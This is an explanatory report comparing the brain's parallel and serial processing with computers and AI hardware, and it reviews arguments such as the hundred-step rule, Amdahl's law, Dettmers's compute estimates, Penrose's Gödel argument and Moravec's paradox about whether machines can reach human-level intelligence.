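# Whether machines can match the human brain's parallel and serial processing, and what is still unknown about cognition

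## Parallel and serial processing in brains and computers

The human brain contains about 86 billion nerve cells, or neurons. Each is slow compared with electronics, but the brain is powerful because an enormous number of them work at the same time. For most of their history, computers instead had few working parts and ran them extremely fast, one instruction after another. People have asked since the 1940s whether such a machine can do the work of a brain. The question has become practical now that companies are trying to build human-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do the full range of human intellectual work at least as well as people.

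Three views dominate the debate. Some people argue that machines that match the human brain must be far off because nobody can explain how the brain produces thought. Others hold that machines must first master what simple animals do, such as finding a way across rough ground. A third group thinks engineers can build such machines without understanding the brain at all.

All three rely on the distinction between parallel and serial processing. In parallel processing, many operations happen at the same time. In serial processing, they happen one after another, and each needs the result of the one before. Ten cooks can peel a sack of potatoes in about a tenth of the time one cook needs, but they cannot bake a loaf any faster, because the dough has to rise before it goes into the oven.

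### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron collects signals from other cells through branches called dendrites and sends its own signal along a long fibre called an axon. This signal is a spike, a sharp rise in voltage that lasts a few milliseconds, according to Scientific American's *How Nerve Cells Communicate*. Spikes on a given axon are all about the same size, so their rate and timing carry the information. The axon ends at a synapse, a junction where the neuron releases a chemical that triggers an electrical signal in the next cell. That cell adds up the signals from all its synapses and, in the simplest account, fires its own spike once the total passes a threshold.

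In Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (2018), the neurobiologist Liqun Luo estimated that neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second and that the fastest chemical synapses take about one millisecond to transmit a signal. A neuron can therefore perform roughly a thousand basic operations a second. Luo compared this with ten billion a second for a personal computer, which is ten million times as many.

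The count of 86 billion neurons is fairly recent. Textbooks long gave 100 billion, a figure that the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel traced to hearsay. In BrainFacts' *How Many Neurons Are in the Brain?*, she describes dissolving whole brains into a liquid and counting the cell nuclei, which avoids the problem that thin slices from different regions give very different densities. The 86 billion figure still has critics. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, asked whether anybody really knows the number, and Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended it against complaints about sample size and method. A difference of 15 percent would not affect the comparison with computers.

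The number of connections is less certain and matters more. Scientific American's *The 10 Most Mind-Blowing Discoveries About the Brain in 2025* (2025) gives roughly 100 trillion synapses, which is consistent with Luo's average of about 1,000 connections per neuron. Other estimates are as high as 10,000 per neuron, which would make the total ten times larger.

This wiring also compensates for the imprecision of individual neurons. A single neuron represents a quantity, such as the brightness of a light, with a precision of about 1 in 100. If 100 neurons carry the same quantity and their noise is independent, a cell that averages them reduces the error by a factor of 10, the square root of 100, to about 1 in 1,000. Luo gives the example of a tennis player returning a serve, which requires both parallel and serial processing. Circuits in the retina extract the ball's position, direction and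 speed in parallel within two or three synapses, and the motor cortex later sends commands to the legs, trunk, arm and wrist at the same time. But signals must still travel in sequence from the eye to the brain, then to the spinal cord and the muscles.

### Von Neumann's comparison

The mathematician John von Neumann, whose 1940s design still underlies most computers, laid out the basic comparison between brains and computers in *The Computer and the Brain*, published in 1958, the year after his death. In the book, which grew out of an invitation to lecture at Yale, he compared the neuron with the vacuum tubes and early transistors of his day.

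| | Neuron | Vacuum tube or transistor, 1950s | Which is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before it can act again | about a hundredth of a second | a millionth to a ten-millionth of a second | the artificial part, by 10,000 to 100,000 times |
| Space per unit | about a ten-millionth of a cubic centimetre | 10 to 100 cubic centimetres | the neuron, by 100 million to a billion times |
| Power per unit | about a billionth of a watt | a tenth of a watt (transistor) to 10 watts (tube) | the neuron, by roughly the same factor |
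| Units in one system | about 10 billion, on the estimate of the time | 3,000 to 30,000 | the brain |

Von Neumann divided nerve tissue's advantage in size by its disadvantage in speed and concluded that, for the same volume or power, it performed about 10,000 times as many elementary actions per second as artificial components. He also concluded that small, slow parts favour a system that takes in and processes many items at once, while large, fast parts favour one that handles them in turn. He therefore expected efficient brains to be highly parallel and efficient computers to be mostly serial.

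The book's figures for artificial components are out of date, since a modern chip holds billions of transistors, but its argument about precision has held up better. *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015) gives his estimate of a neural circuit's precision as about 1 percent. In a long calculation, each step works on the output of the step before, so early errors grow. If every step inflated a number by 1 percent, the answer after a hundred steps would be 2.7 times the correct value. Computers of the 1950s avoided this problem by carrying ten or twelve decimal places, but the brain has no comparable precision. Von Neumann inferred that the brain's internal code, whatever it is, must use far fewer successive steps than written mathematics does. He pointed to the retina, which reorganises an entire image in three steps.

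### The hundred-step rule

The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard turned the slowness of neurons into a test for theories of the mind in 1982. Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987), in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, give the argument in its compact form. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron needs a few milliseconds to act. At 5 milliseconds a step, half a second leaves room for 100 steps in order:

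0.5 seconds ÷ 0.005 seconds = 100

The best artificial intelligence programs of the time needed millions of steps for the same tasks and did them less well. Feldman (1986) concluded in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge* that the rule eliminates any conventional computer program as a model of how the brain does such tasks.

The rule limits what this report calls serial depth, the number of steps in a computation that must happen in order, however many processors there are. It does not limit the total amount of work. If all 86 billion neurons acted at every step, they would perform 8.6 trillion actions in that half second. The figure of 100 is only an order of magnitude. It would be 500 with 1 millisecond per step and 50 with 10 milliseconds. A neuron whose dendrites also compute performs more than one operation per step, but none of these adjustments brings the figure close to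 a million.

Feldman and his colleagues used the Necker cube to show what a computation with so few steps might look like. People see this drawing of a wire-frame cube with one corner nearest to them and then, suddenly, with the opposite corner nearest. The researchers built a network of 26 simple units with 138 links between them. Some units represented local judgments ("this corner is closer than that one"), and two represented the whole cube seen one way or the other. Compatible units excited each other, and incompatible units suppressed each other. Each unit kept adjusting its activity in response to the units linked to it. The local judgments changed together as the network settled into one consistent reading, without any part of it working through a list of possibilities.

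Parallelism also has limits. It needs more processing units, and a brain cannot solve every serial problem by adding neurons. Each eye sends about a million fibres to the brain. A vision system with a dedicated neuron for every possible line between two points in the image would need a million times a million neurons, or a trillion, which is more than ten times as many as the brain has.

The hundred-step rule also covers only tasks that take about a second or less. An hour spent on a proof allows 720,000 steps of 5 milliseconds each. The rule is therefore good evidence about recognition but weak evidence about deliberate reasoning, where people seem to follow one line of thought at a time.

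### Trading time for processors

A serial machine can carry out any parallel process that a program can describe. Suppose a network has a million units that all change at once. The machine keeps a table of their current states, uses it to compute the new state of unit 1, writes the result in a second table, and does the same for every other unit. The second table then replaces the first, completing one step of the parallel process. The result is exactly the same as if all the units had changed together. The Rochester simulator, which Feldman's group used to build the Necker cube network, called a separate piece of code for each unit and each link.

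A serial computer needs extra time and memory to reproduce the brain's parallel processing. As a very crude estimate, if each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses counts as one operation per step, a computer that performs ten billion operations a second needs 10,000 seconds, nearly three hours, for a single step. The hundred steps of one act of recognition would take it more than eleven days. The computer also has to store every intermediate result until a later operation needs it, as von Neumann had already pointed out.

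Some serial jobs can be made parallel, but others perhaps cannot. A person adding 1,024 numbers with a running total performs 1,023 additions in a row. With enough helpers, the numbers can be added in 512 pairs, the sums in 256 pairs, and so on, giving the answer after 10 rounds. The amount of work is the same, but the serial depth falls from 1,023 to 10. As von Neumann observed, this kind of conversion may require a different method, and for some procedures there may be none. One possible example is squaring a large number, keeping the remainder after dividing by another large number, and repeating the operation on the remainder a million times. Each squaring needs the previous remainder. Unless the divisor has some special feature to exploit, nobody knows how a thousand processors could finish much sooner than one, though nobody has proved that it is impossible.

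### Amdahl's law

Most real jobs are mixtures. The computer architect Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that the serial part of a job sets a ceiling on what extra processors can do for it. If a fraction *p* of the running time can be spread over *N* processors and the rest cannot, the job speeds up by a factor of

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

If 95 percent of a job can run in parallel, *p* is 0.95, and the job runs about 10.3 times faster with 20 processors and 19.6 times faster with 1,000. Adding processors shortens only the parallel part, so a job that takes 20 hours on one processor will always need more than the one hour its serial part takes. The speedup therefore can't exceed 20, however many processors are used.

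Amdahl's law assumes a job of fixed size. John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with bigger machines usually take on bigger jobs, and that the parallel part often grows while the serial part stays the same. If a run on 1,000 processors spends 5 percent of its time on serial work and 95 percent on parallel work, a single processor would need about 950 times as long to do the same enlarged job. The two results are consistent, because Amdahl's applies to finishing a given job sooner and Gustafson's to processing more data in the same time.

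Foresight Institute's *HEPP*, a short essay on "human equivalent processing power", applied Amdahl's law to intelligence. If intelligence is strongly serial, adding parallel chips will not help much. If it is mostly parallel, the hardware for artificial intelligence is "basically here" and the remaining work is on software. The essay favoured the parallel answer, mainly because the brain is so parallel. That inference is sound for seeing and recognising, and the hundred-step rule supports it. It is much weaker for a long chain of reasoning, because the brain's structure shows only that each half second of thought involves few serial steps, not that more neurons could do an hour of thought in half a second. Nobody has measured *p*, the fraction of the work that can be done in parallel, for thinking.

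### The hardware and networks behind modern AI

An ordinary computer processor follows a list of instructions. For decades manufacturers made processors faster by raising the rate at which they stepped through instructions. When heat made further increases impractical, manufacturers began putting several processors, or cores, on one chip. A graphics chip has thousands of simple arithmetic units that work at the same time, because it was designed to draw pictures, which involves applying the same small calculation to millions of pixels.

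This turned out to suit artificial neural networks well. A unit in such a network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. A layer of 1,000 units with 1,000 inputs each requires a million multiplications, none of which depends on the result of another. The chip can do large batches of them at once and then add the products in pairs, like the 1,024 numbers above. Training adjusts the weights, which act like the strengths of synapses in a brain.

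Neural networks differ in how much of their processing is serial. In a feedforward network, signals pass once through a fixed number of layers, so the number of serial steps is the same for every problem. A recurrent network feeds its output or internal state back in, so later steps can build on earlier ones. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) fed the activity of a network's inner units back to those same units, so that earlier inputs affected how the network processed each new one. The number of steps then grows with the length of the input. Because each step has to wait for the one before it, much of a parallel chip is left idle.

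The transformer, the design behind most language models, removes that wait. It processes all its input positions at once, layer by layer, so it can take in a page of text in one pass. Within each layer, every position draws in information from the others. To write, the model produces a word or part of a word, adds it to the text and runs again, so each run depends on what the earlier runs produced. A language model is therefore massively parallel within each run and serial from one run to the next. A later section covers some formal results on how much a transformer can compute in a single pass.

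The contrast between a serial computer and a parallel brain is therefore out of date, since it describes the machines that von Neumann knew. SFI Press' *The Genesis of Modern Computing and AI* traces both the serial and parallel designs to a single 1943 paper, in which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed that circuits of neurons carry out logical operations. The serial design dominated the industry for more than half a century, and the parallel one has spread widely only with the recent growth of artificial intelligence. *Brain Wars* notes the irony that von Neumann and Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early neural network, both argued from the small number of steps that a brain can take, yet the technology descended from Rosenblatt's work is now called "deep" learning. But even large networks tend to have only a few dozen to a few hundred layers, which is much closer to Feldman's hundred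 steps than to the millions in the programs he was criticising.

Brains and chips are still wired differently. A neuron receives input from about a thousand other neurons and sends output to about as many, while a transistor has three terminals. A chip makes up for this by keeping the connection weights in memory and fetching them as needed, whereas in a brain the connection itself stores the weight. This difference affects speed and power consumption, but the chip can still compute the same sums.

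### Three meanings of "match"

People who disagree about whether machines can match the brain often mean different things by "match." Multiplying 47 by 36 illustrates three meanings. A pocket calculator matches a careful person's performance, because both get 1,692. A program that multiplies 47 by 6, then 47 by 30, and then adds the results also matches the person's style of processing, because it goes through the same stages in the same order. A model that reproduced the activity of the person's neurons, including the occasional forgotten carry and the reason for it, would have the same internal causes. Researchers call this last kind of copy an emulation.

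Each meaning requires its own evidence. A test score is enough to establish equal performance. To establish a shared style, an investigator has to compare timing and error patterns, such as whether the problems that slow people down also slow the machine. Establishing shared internal causes requires intervention, such as silencing a cell in the animal and its counterpart in the model to see whether both go wrong in the same way. Success in one respect implies little about the others. The Necker cube network has a brain-like style but can only interpret one drawing, and a graphics chip drawing a video game is highly parallel but not intelligent.

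People who think human-level machines are far off because the brain is still unexplained assume, whether or not they say so, that a machine must have the same internal causes as the brain. Gaps in neuroscience delay engineers only if they have to rebuild what is still unexplained. Those who want machines to start with simple animals are mostly thinking of style. They see fast, parallel signaling between senses and muscles as the foundation of abstract thought, although their proposed test, whether a robot can do what the animal does, measures performance. Those who think nobody needs to understand the brain care only about performance. By their standard, a machine that did all of a scientist's work would have matched the scientist even if nothing inside it resembled a neuron.

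## The view that the brain's unexplained workings put human-level machines far off

The argument that human-level machines must wait for neuroscience has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Human intelligence depends on certain functions of the brain.
2. Nobody yet understands some of those functions.
3. People cannot build what they do not understand.
4. Human-level machines must therefore wait until neuroscience has explained the missing functions.

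Hardly anyone disputes premises 1 and 2, but the other two views reject premise 3. *AGI isn't close*, an essay written for the Future Fund Worldview Prize, presents a version of premise 3. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, a common name for human-level machine intelligence.) The essay draws on the philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch, and claims that people must improve their knowledge in several areas before anyone can program a machine to think and create explanations.

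Whether premise 3 is true depends heavily on what "program" means. The premise is close to true of hand-written software, because somebody who writes out every step of a procedure has to know the steps. It is much more doubtful for things that people breed or train. Farmers improved wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. A defender of premise 3 can answer that the farmers started with a working plant, whereas nobody has a working artificial mind to start from.

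The argument also assumes, without saying so, that neuroscience will take a long time to fill the gaps. Even if human-level machines must wait for that work, the claim that they are far off depends on this forecast, which needs its own evidence.

Nobody can explain how the brain does some things that machines already do by other means, but these gaps in knowledge need not delay engineers. Other gaps might involve abilities that machines lack, and those could delay them.

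### What a single neuron can do

The units in artificial networks are based on the simplest account of a neuron, as a cell that only adds up its inputs and fires. Real neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, are more complicated. Their dendrites are branches that carry thousands of synapses and have electrical behaviour of their own. Much of this behaviour comes from the NMDA receptor, a channel at the synapse that passes much more current when the voltage around it is already raised. A signal at one synapse therefore has more effect if neighbouring synapses are active too, so the branch responds to combinations of signals as well as to their sum.

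In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020; published in *Neuron* in 2021), Beniaguev, Segev and London measured how complicated this makes a neuron. They took a detailed computer model of one large cell from a rat's cortex, fed its synapses random spikes and recorded when it fired. Then they trained artificial networks of various sizes to predict, millisecond by millisecond, whether the cell would fire. The size of the smallest network that succeeds is a rough measure of the cell's complexity.

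The researchers scored each network by the chance that it rates a random millisecond with a spike above a random millisecond without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. For a textbook neuron with 100 synapses that only adds its inputs and fires, a network with a single inner unit scored 0.997. Matching the detailed cell took a network with seven layers of 128 units each, which scored 0.991 and accounted for 94.6 percent of the variation in the cell's voltage. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell, one layer of 128 units did just as well. Reproducing a single dendritic branch with nine synapses took four units, one of which responded most when the synapses fired in order from the tip of the branch towards the cell body.

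ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' own brain science centre in Jerusalem, equates one real neuron with 600 to 900 simple artificial ones. Human neurons may be even more complex. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that networks of every depth tested predicted the behaviour of a human cell less accurately than that of the corresponding rat cell.

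These figures describe a simulated neuron that received random input, and no one has shown that a living brain uses all this capacity. Beniaguev and colleagues also call their network size an upper bound, since their training may have failed to find a smaller network. If these figures are taken at face value, though, a hundred neural steps in half a second could correspond to as many as 700 layers of an artificial network. The cortex's 16 billion or so neurons, at 896 units each, would correspond to about 14 trillion artificial units.

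This is the best biological evidence that simple comparisons between brains and artificial networks overstate how well the networks measure up. But it doesn't identify anything that machines can't do, since an ordinary artificial network reproduced the cell's behaviour and ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed model. Researchers still don't know what the brain uses its dendrites for.

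### Dettmers's estimate of the brain's computing power

In 2015 Tim Dettmers, a researcher who became known for making large neural networks run on less hardware, based a forecast on the complexity of neurons. In *The Brain vs Deep Learning*, he disputed the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that computers would equal the brain's computing power by about 2020 and that strong artificial intelligence would follow by 2030. According to Dettmers, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying the number of neurons by the number of synapses on each and by the number of times a neuron fires per second.

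Dettmers began with his own counts, which put three quarters of the brain's 86 billion neurons in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, with an average of 25,000 synapses each. They put the remaining quarter in the cerebrum, with 5,000 to 15,000 synapses each, for a total of about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ synapses. At his firing rate of 200 spikes a second, the simple method would give about 3.7 × 10¹⁷ operations a second.

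Dettmers then argued that the simple method misses most of the brain's computation. He followed a signal from one neuron to the next and matched each stage to a part of a convolutional network, a design that slides small filters across an image. The amount of chemical that arrives at a synapse, multiplied by the number of receptors there, corresponds to a weighted input. Dendrites can also produce local spikes that amplify the signals on neighbouring branches, and he compared these with a network operation that keeps only the strongest of several nearby signals. He concluded that one neuron resembles a whole convolutional network. His final estimate was about 10²¹ operations a second, some 2,700 times the result of the simple method, and most of the increase comes from treating each neuron as a network. He called it a lower bound because he had left out the contribution of genes and proteins.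 He thought computers would fall so far short that a technological singularity, meaning runaway progress driven by superhuman machines, was unlikely this century.

Dettmers's inputs are unreliable. His list also gives the adult brain 10 trillion synapses in total, about 180 times fewer than his averages imply. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, note that neurons in the mammalian cortex average only a few spikes a second. If he assumed four spikes a second instead of 200, the cortex's contribution to his total would fall by a factor of 50.

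A bigger problem is that copying a mechanism can take far more computation than doing its job. Simulating the voltage in every transistor of a pocket calculator, for instance, takes vastly more computation than adding two numbers. Steven Byrnes's *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near* disputed the 10²¹ figure, and in December 2025 he added that he was more confident than ever in that part of his criticism. One reader's comment that Dettmers's analysis becomes much more reasonable if its subject is whole brain emulation instead of AGI seems right. For example, Beniaguev and colleagues' network gave nearly the same output as the detailed neuron model with a small fraction of the computation.

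About five years after the original post, Dettmers wrote that his opinion had not changed and that AGI would be physically impossible on classical computers. Components cannot be smaller than atoms, a chip can shed only a limited amount of heat, and signals between chips cannot travel faster than light. He thought another hundredfold gain in capability was realistic, with a further factor of ten to a hundred from networks that spread better over many chips. He argued that growing a brain biologically would not get around the problem, because engineers would have to understand it protein by protein and their instruments are too large to measure it. Under his strict definition, an AGI must not make silly mistakes that a competent person would avoid. He said his forecast would be quite different if a machine only had to solve problems better than people on average.

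Dettmers returned to the subject in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025). In a passage reproduced in *Quoting Tim Dettmers* (2025), he complains that people discuss superintelligence as a philosophical thought experiment and forget that "computation is physical". A few weeks later, on FirstMark's podcast *The End of GPU Scaling?*, he argued that graphics chips will not improve meaningfully and that moving data in and out of memory is a main obstacle. Dan Fu replied, according to the summary in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), that developers leave much of the capacity of current chips unused and that better software could yield another order of magnitude. Dettmers still considers the technology useful. He wrote soon afterwards that AI agents should produce more than 90 percent of code and text, and that a model had produced over 95 percent of the text of *Why AGI Will Not Happen*.

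None of this relies on premise 3. The main obstacle Dettmers identifies is the physical resources that computation requires, and it would remain even if neuroscientists explained every synapse.

### How the brain adjusts its synapses

When a child mispronounces a word, some of her roughly 100 trillion synapses have to change for her to do better next time. Most of them had nothing to do with the mistake. Researchers call the problem of finding the right ones "credit assignment".

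Artificial networks learn with an algorithm called back-propagation. It compares the network's output with the correct answer and works backwards, layer by layer, calculating how much each weight contributed to the error. Then it changes every weight slightly to reduce the error. It is hard to see how a brain could do the same. Spikes normally travel along an axon in only one direction, and the calculation requires a synapse to have access to the strengths of other synapses several cells further on, which it has no obvious way to get. Neuroscientists have found local rules instead. For example, a synapse can strengthen if the sending cell fires just before the receiving cell, and weaken if the order is reversed. Nobody has shown how such rules could enable a brain to learn a language. The review *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* calls it an open question how the brain could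 implement back-propagation.

Researchers have proposed mechanisms by which the brain might learn. Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards (2017), in *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites*, built a model in which each neuron receives sensory signals in one compartment and feedback from higher layers in another. This separation makes it possible to coordinate changes across layers, and the network learned to sort images better than a single-layer network could. Moldwin and Segev (2020), in *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*, applied a much older learning rule to a detailed simulation of one neuron. The simulated cell could perform tasks such as sorting up to 2,000 input patterns into two classes. Both results show that a brain-like mechanism could work, but not that the brain uses it.

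Machines can clearly learn, and back-propagation may well be a better algorithm than whatever the brain uses, but they need far more material. Someone who heard speech for 16 hours a day for 80 years, at 160 words a minute, would hear about 4.5 billion words, while large language models train on trillions. People also keep learning all their lives, whereas developers usually fix a language model's weights after training, partly because new training can damage old skills. Here, something neuroscience has not explained seems to coincide with something machines do less well, which makes learning the best biological case for premise 3. It is still unclear whether the brain's learning rule explains the difference, because people also start with whatever evolution built into the genome and learn from sight and touch as well as from words. Developers have also made up for slow learning with more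 data.

### Where the brain stores memories

Zheng and Meister note that most neuroscientists think the brain stores memories in the strengths of its synapses and, to some extent, in properties of individual neurons. Some experiments don't fit this view well. In *Engram cells retain memory under retrograde amnesia*, Ryan, Tonegawa and colleagues (2015) trained mice to fear a particular cage, then gave them a drug that blocks the lasting strengthening of synapses. The mice later showed no fear in the cage. But when the researchers used light to switch on the cells that had been active during training, the mice froze, a sign of fear. The memory had survived without the usual strengthening, and the researchers suggested that the pattern of connections between those cells had preserved it.

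In *RNA from Trained Aplysia Can Induce an Epigenetic Engram for Long-Term Sensitization in Untrained Aplysia* (2018), Bédécarrats, Glanzman and colleagues gave sea slugs electric shocks until the animals' defensive reflex lasted longer than normal, then injected their RNA into slugs that had never been shocked. The untrained slugs' reflex lasted longer too. This is evidence that some memory is stored in molecules inside cells, though a longer reflex is much simpler than the memory of a face or a fact.

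Computers can already store plenty of information, so this is only a gap in knowledge of the brain. It would matter a great deal to anyone trying to copy a particular person's brain, because a map of its connections would not include any information stored in molecules.

### Two estimates of a lifetime's storage

Knight (2025) argues in *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* that a lifetime of conscious experience requires about 9.5 × 10¹⁵ bits, more than the brain can hold. But Zheng and Meister estimate that everything a person takes in over a lifetime, plus the genome, comes to about 5 gigabytes, or roughly 4 × 10¹⁰ bits. Knight's figure is about 250,000 times theirs.

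Knight divides experience into frames, each the smallest moment that a person can tell apart from the next. He allows 25,000 bits per frame for vision, 320 for hearing, 40 each for smell and taste, and 150,000 for touch. The touch figure comes from 15,000 distinguishable points on the skin at 10 bits each. The parts add up to 175,400, which he rounds up to 200,000. He then multiplies by 15 frames a second over 100 years without sleep:

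200,000 bits × 15 per second × 3.16 billion seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10¹⁵ bits

He calculates the brain's capacity as 2.8 × 10¹⁵ bits by multiplying 86 billion neurons by 7,000 synapses per neuron and 4.7 bits per synapse. The requirement is 3.4 times that capacity.

Zheng and Meister also assume 100 years without sleep, but they use a rate of 10 bits a second, their estimate of how fast people can take in information and act on it. They add 6 billion bits for the genome.

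| | Knight | Zheng and Meister |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 100 years, 24 hours a day | 100 years, 24 hours a day |
| What counts | every sensation a person could tell apart | what a person can perceive and memorise |
| Bits per second | 3,000,000 | 10 |
| Genome | not included | 6 billion bits |
| Total | about 1.2 million gigabytes | about 5 gigabytes |

The period is the same, so the whole difference comes from the rate. Three million divided by 10 is 300,000, and including the genome lowers the ratio to about 250,000. Touch makes up most of Knight's rate. He counts 150,000 new bits for it 15 times a second, even for somebody lying still in bed whose skin feels almost the same thing it felt a fifteenth of a second earlier.

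The high rate is a problem only if the brain cannot discard old frames. Knight says it cannot, because experience depends on history. His example is a sip of red wine, which feels different if the previous sip was white. He infers that the brain must hold every earlier frame, whether or not the person remembers it.

The inference fails because a person's state can depend on their whole history without recording all of it. Suppose somebody reads out a long number one digit at a time, and a listener has to find its remainder after division by 7. She needs to remember only the current remainder. At each new digit she multiplies it by 10, adds the digit, divides by 7 and keeps the new remainder. The digits 3, 6, 5 leave her with 1, while 6, 5, 3 leave her with 2. Her answer depends on every digit and on their order, yet it is always one of seven values, so three bits can hold it even if the number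 has a billion digits. Likewise, the wine drinker needs only an expectation of white wine, not a recording of the last sip. Knight's examples come nowhere near showing what his total requires, which is that every possible history leaves a person in a different state today. A single changed sensation on one patch of skin fifty years ago would then still have to make a difference to experience now.

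The factor of 3.4 is also sensitive to the inputs, even within Knight's own method. With an 80-year life, eight hours of sleep a night and the unrounded 175,400 bits, the requirement falls to 4.4 × 10¹⁵ bits. With 10,000 synapses per neuron, the top of the range he cites, the capacity rises to 4.0 × 10¹⁵ bits, nearly equal to that requirement.

Zheng and Meister's figure could be too low. Their table of measured rates goes up to 50 bits a second for recognising objects, which would bring the total to about 20 gigabytes. The brain may also absorb information that never reaches awareness. Zheng and Meister answer this objection with an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens' brains adapted to seeing a 40-degree range of angles instead of the usual 180, a change that amounts to only about two bits. But the experiment covers only one kind of learning,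 so it is weak evidence of how much a pianist's practice stores. Still, if unconscious learning made their original figure a thousand times larger, the total would be 5 terabytes, a tenth of the 50 terabytes they calculate the synapses could hold.

Even if Knight's requirement were correct, it would limit brains but not machines, since about 60 hard drives of 20 terabytes each could hold 9.5 × 10¹⁵ bits.

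### Arguments that computers can never match human thought

There are three well-known arguments for the stronger view that computers, or at least computers of a certain kind, can never do what people do.

When most artificial intelligence programs applied explicit rules to explicit facts, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that human skill works differently. A learner driver follows rules about when to change gear, but an experienced driver responds to the feel of the car and could not state a rule for it. Rules are also not enough by themselves, because someone has to judge when a rule applies, and rules for that judgment would raise the same problem. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described a test with Julio Kaplan, an international chess master. Kaplan had to add up numbers read aloud about once a second while playing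 at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. He more than held his own, which suggested that he was recognising good moves rather than working them out step by step.

Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of his day. The main reply is that his argument applies to one method of programming, not to machines in general. A trained neural network follows rules of arithmetic, but nobody gives it rules for driving or chess. It learns patterns from examples, which is much closer to Dreyfus's own account of expertise. He knew about such networks and later argued that they would generalise as people do only if they shared human needs and a human body. Experiments can test this claim about what machines would have to learn from.

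Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that mathematical understanding is not a computation. He relied on a theorem published in 1931 by Kurt Gödel, who showed how to construct a true statement that cannot be proved by a given set of formal rules. The theorem applies to any consistent set of rules that covers basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list. Penrose reasoned that if a program captured everything a human mathematician can establish, a mathematician who understood the program could construct its Gödel statement and see that it is true. The program could not prove that statement, so it would not capture everything the mathematician can establish. Penrose concluded that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can reproduce, and he looked for it in quantum effects inside neurons.

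The usual reply is that the Gödel statement is sure to be true only if the program is consistent, meaning that it never contradicts itself, and a mathematician has no way to verify this for a program as complicated as her own mind. She can prove only that the statement is true if the program is consistent, and the program can prove that too. Human mathematicians also make mistakes, so the program that describes them might be inconsistent. The physics is also in doubt. Max Tegmark (2000), in *Importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes*, calculated that the relevant quantum states would collapse within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, roughly ten billion times faster than a neuron acts. Penrose's supporters dispute the calculation, but they have not shown that such states contribute to reasoning.

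In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith use the mathematics of complex systems to argue that no computer can reproduce human intelligence. The brain and body form a system that constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, changes its own structure and behaves differently in different contexts. Landgrebe and Smith argue that no mathematical model can predict such a system well enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that computers can run only mathematical models. One of their main examples is conversation, in which a remark can change the meaning of everything said before it. Their argument strengthens premise 3 by claiming that nobody will ever be able to model the functions that matter, however long neuroscience continues.

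The main reply is that a machine can say something sensible without predicting what a particular person would say. Similarly, a good weather model can generate a year of realistic Paris weather, even though no model can predict whether it will rain there on a given afternoon next year. Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject without containing a model of anyone's brain. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that fluent text falls short of real mastery of language, but then they need a test of mastery that does not simply require a human brain. Their argument is much stronger against emulating a particular person, because small errors in the model would accumulate and the copy would drift away from the original.

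## The view that machines must first match what simple animals can do

Some researchers argue that intelligence rests on perceiving the world, moving through it and learning from little experience, all of which animals do well and machines do badly. Abstract thought came late in evolution and, in their view, depends on these older abilities, so machines need them before they can reach human level. These researchers think language models started in the wrong place by learning to converse from written text, which no animal ever did.

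Few roboticists deny that animals are ahead of machines in physical skill. The dispute is over whether physical skill has to come first.

### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could match adults on intelligence tests and at draughts, but could not see or move about nearly as well as a one-year-old. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection has been improving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so a machine has to meet a very high standard. Moravec described abstract thought as "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old". Evolution has had little time to improve it, so people are probably not very good at it, and a machine can overtake them more easily.

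The old skills are also unconscious, like those of Dreyfus's experienced driver, so a programmer in 1988 had no procedure to write down.

An essay from the research group Epoch AI calls the evolutionary explanation important but inadequate. It points out that basic communication is also an old skill, yet computers exchange data much faster than people do. This example is not very strong, because data speed is only a small part of communication. Vision is a better example because it is about 500 million years old, yet by 2015 networks trained on labelled photographs were making fewer errors than a human tester on a standard image-sorting test.

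A lack of data may explain the pattern better than how long ago a skill evolved. The internet holds billions of pictures and trillions of words, but hardly anyone has recorded what a hand feels as it fastens a button. If data is the obstacle, robots should improve quickly once someone collects enough of these recordings, but if Moravec is right, physical skill will stay difficult even then.

### Brooks's robots

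Rodney Brooks, who led the mobile robot group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, based a research programme on the evolutionary argument. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) argued against the assumption that intelligence consists of manipulating symbols, such as a program's internal labels for "box" and "banana". He proposed the "physical grounding hypothesis", that an intelligent system must get its knowledge from physical sensors and express its goals through physical action.

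Brooks's evidence included a timeline of evolution. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, fish about 550 million years ago, humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. If the whole period lasted one day, humans would appear 62 seconds before midnight and writing in the last eighth of a second. Brooks concluded that language and reasoning are "rather simple" once a creature can sense its surroundings and move around in them.

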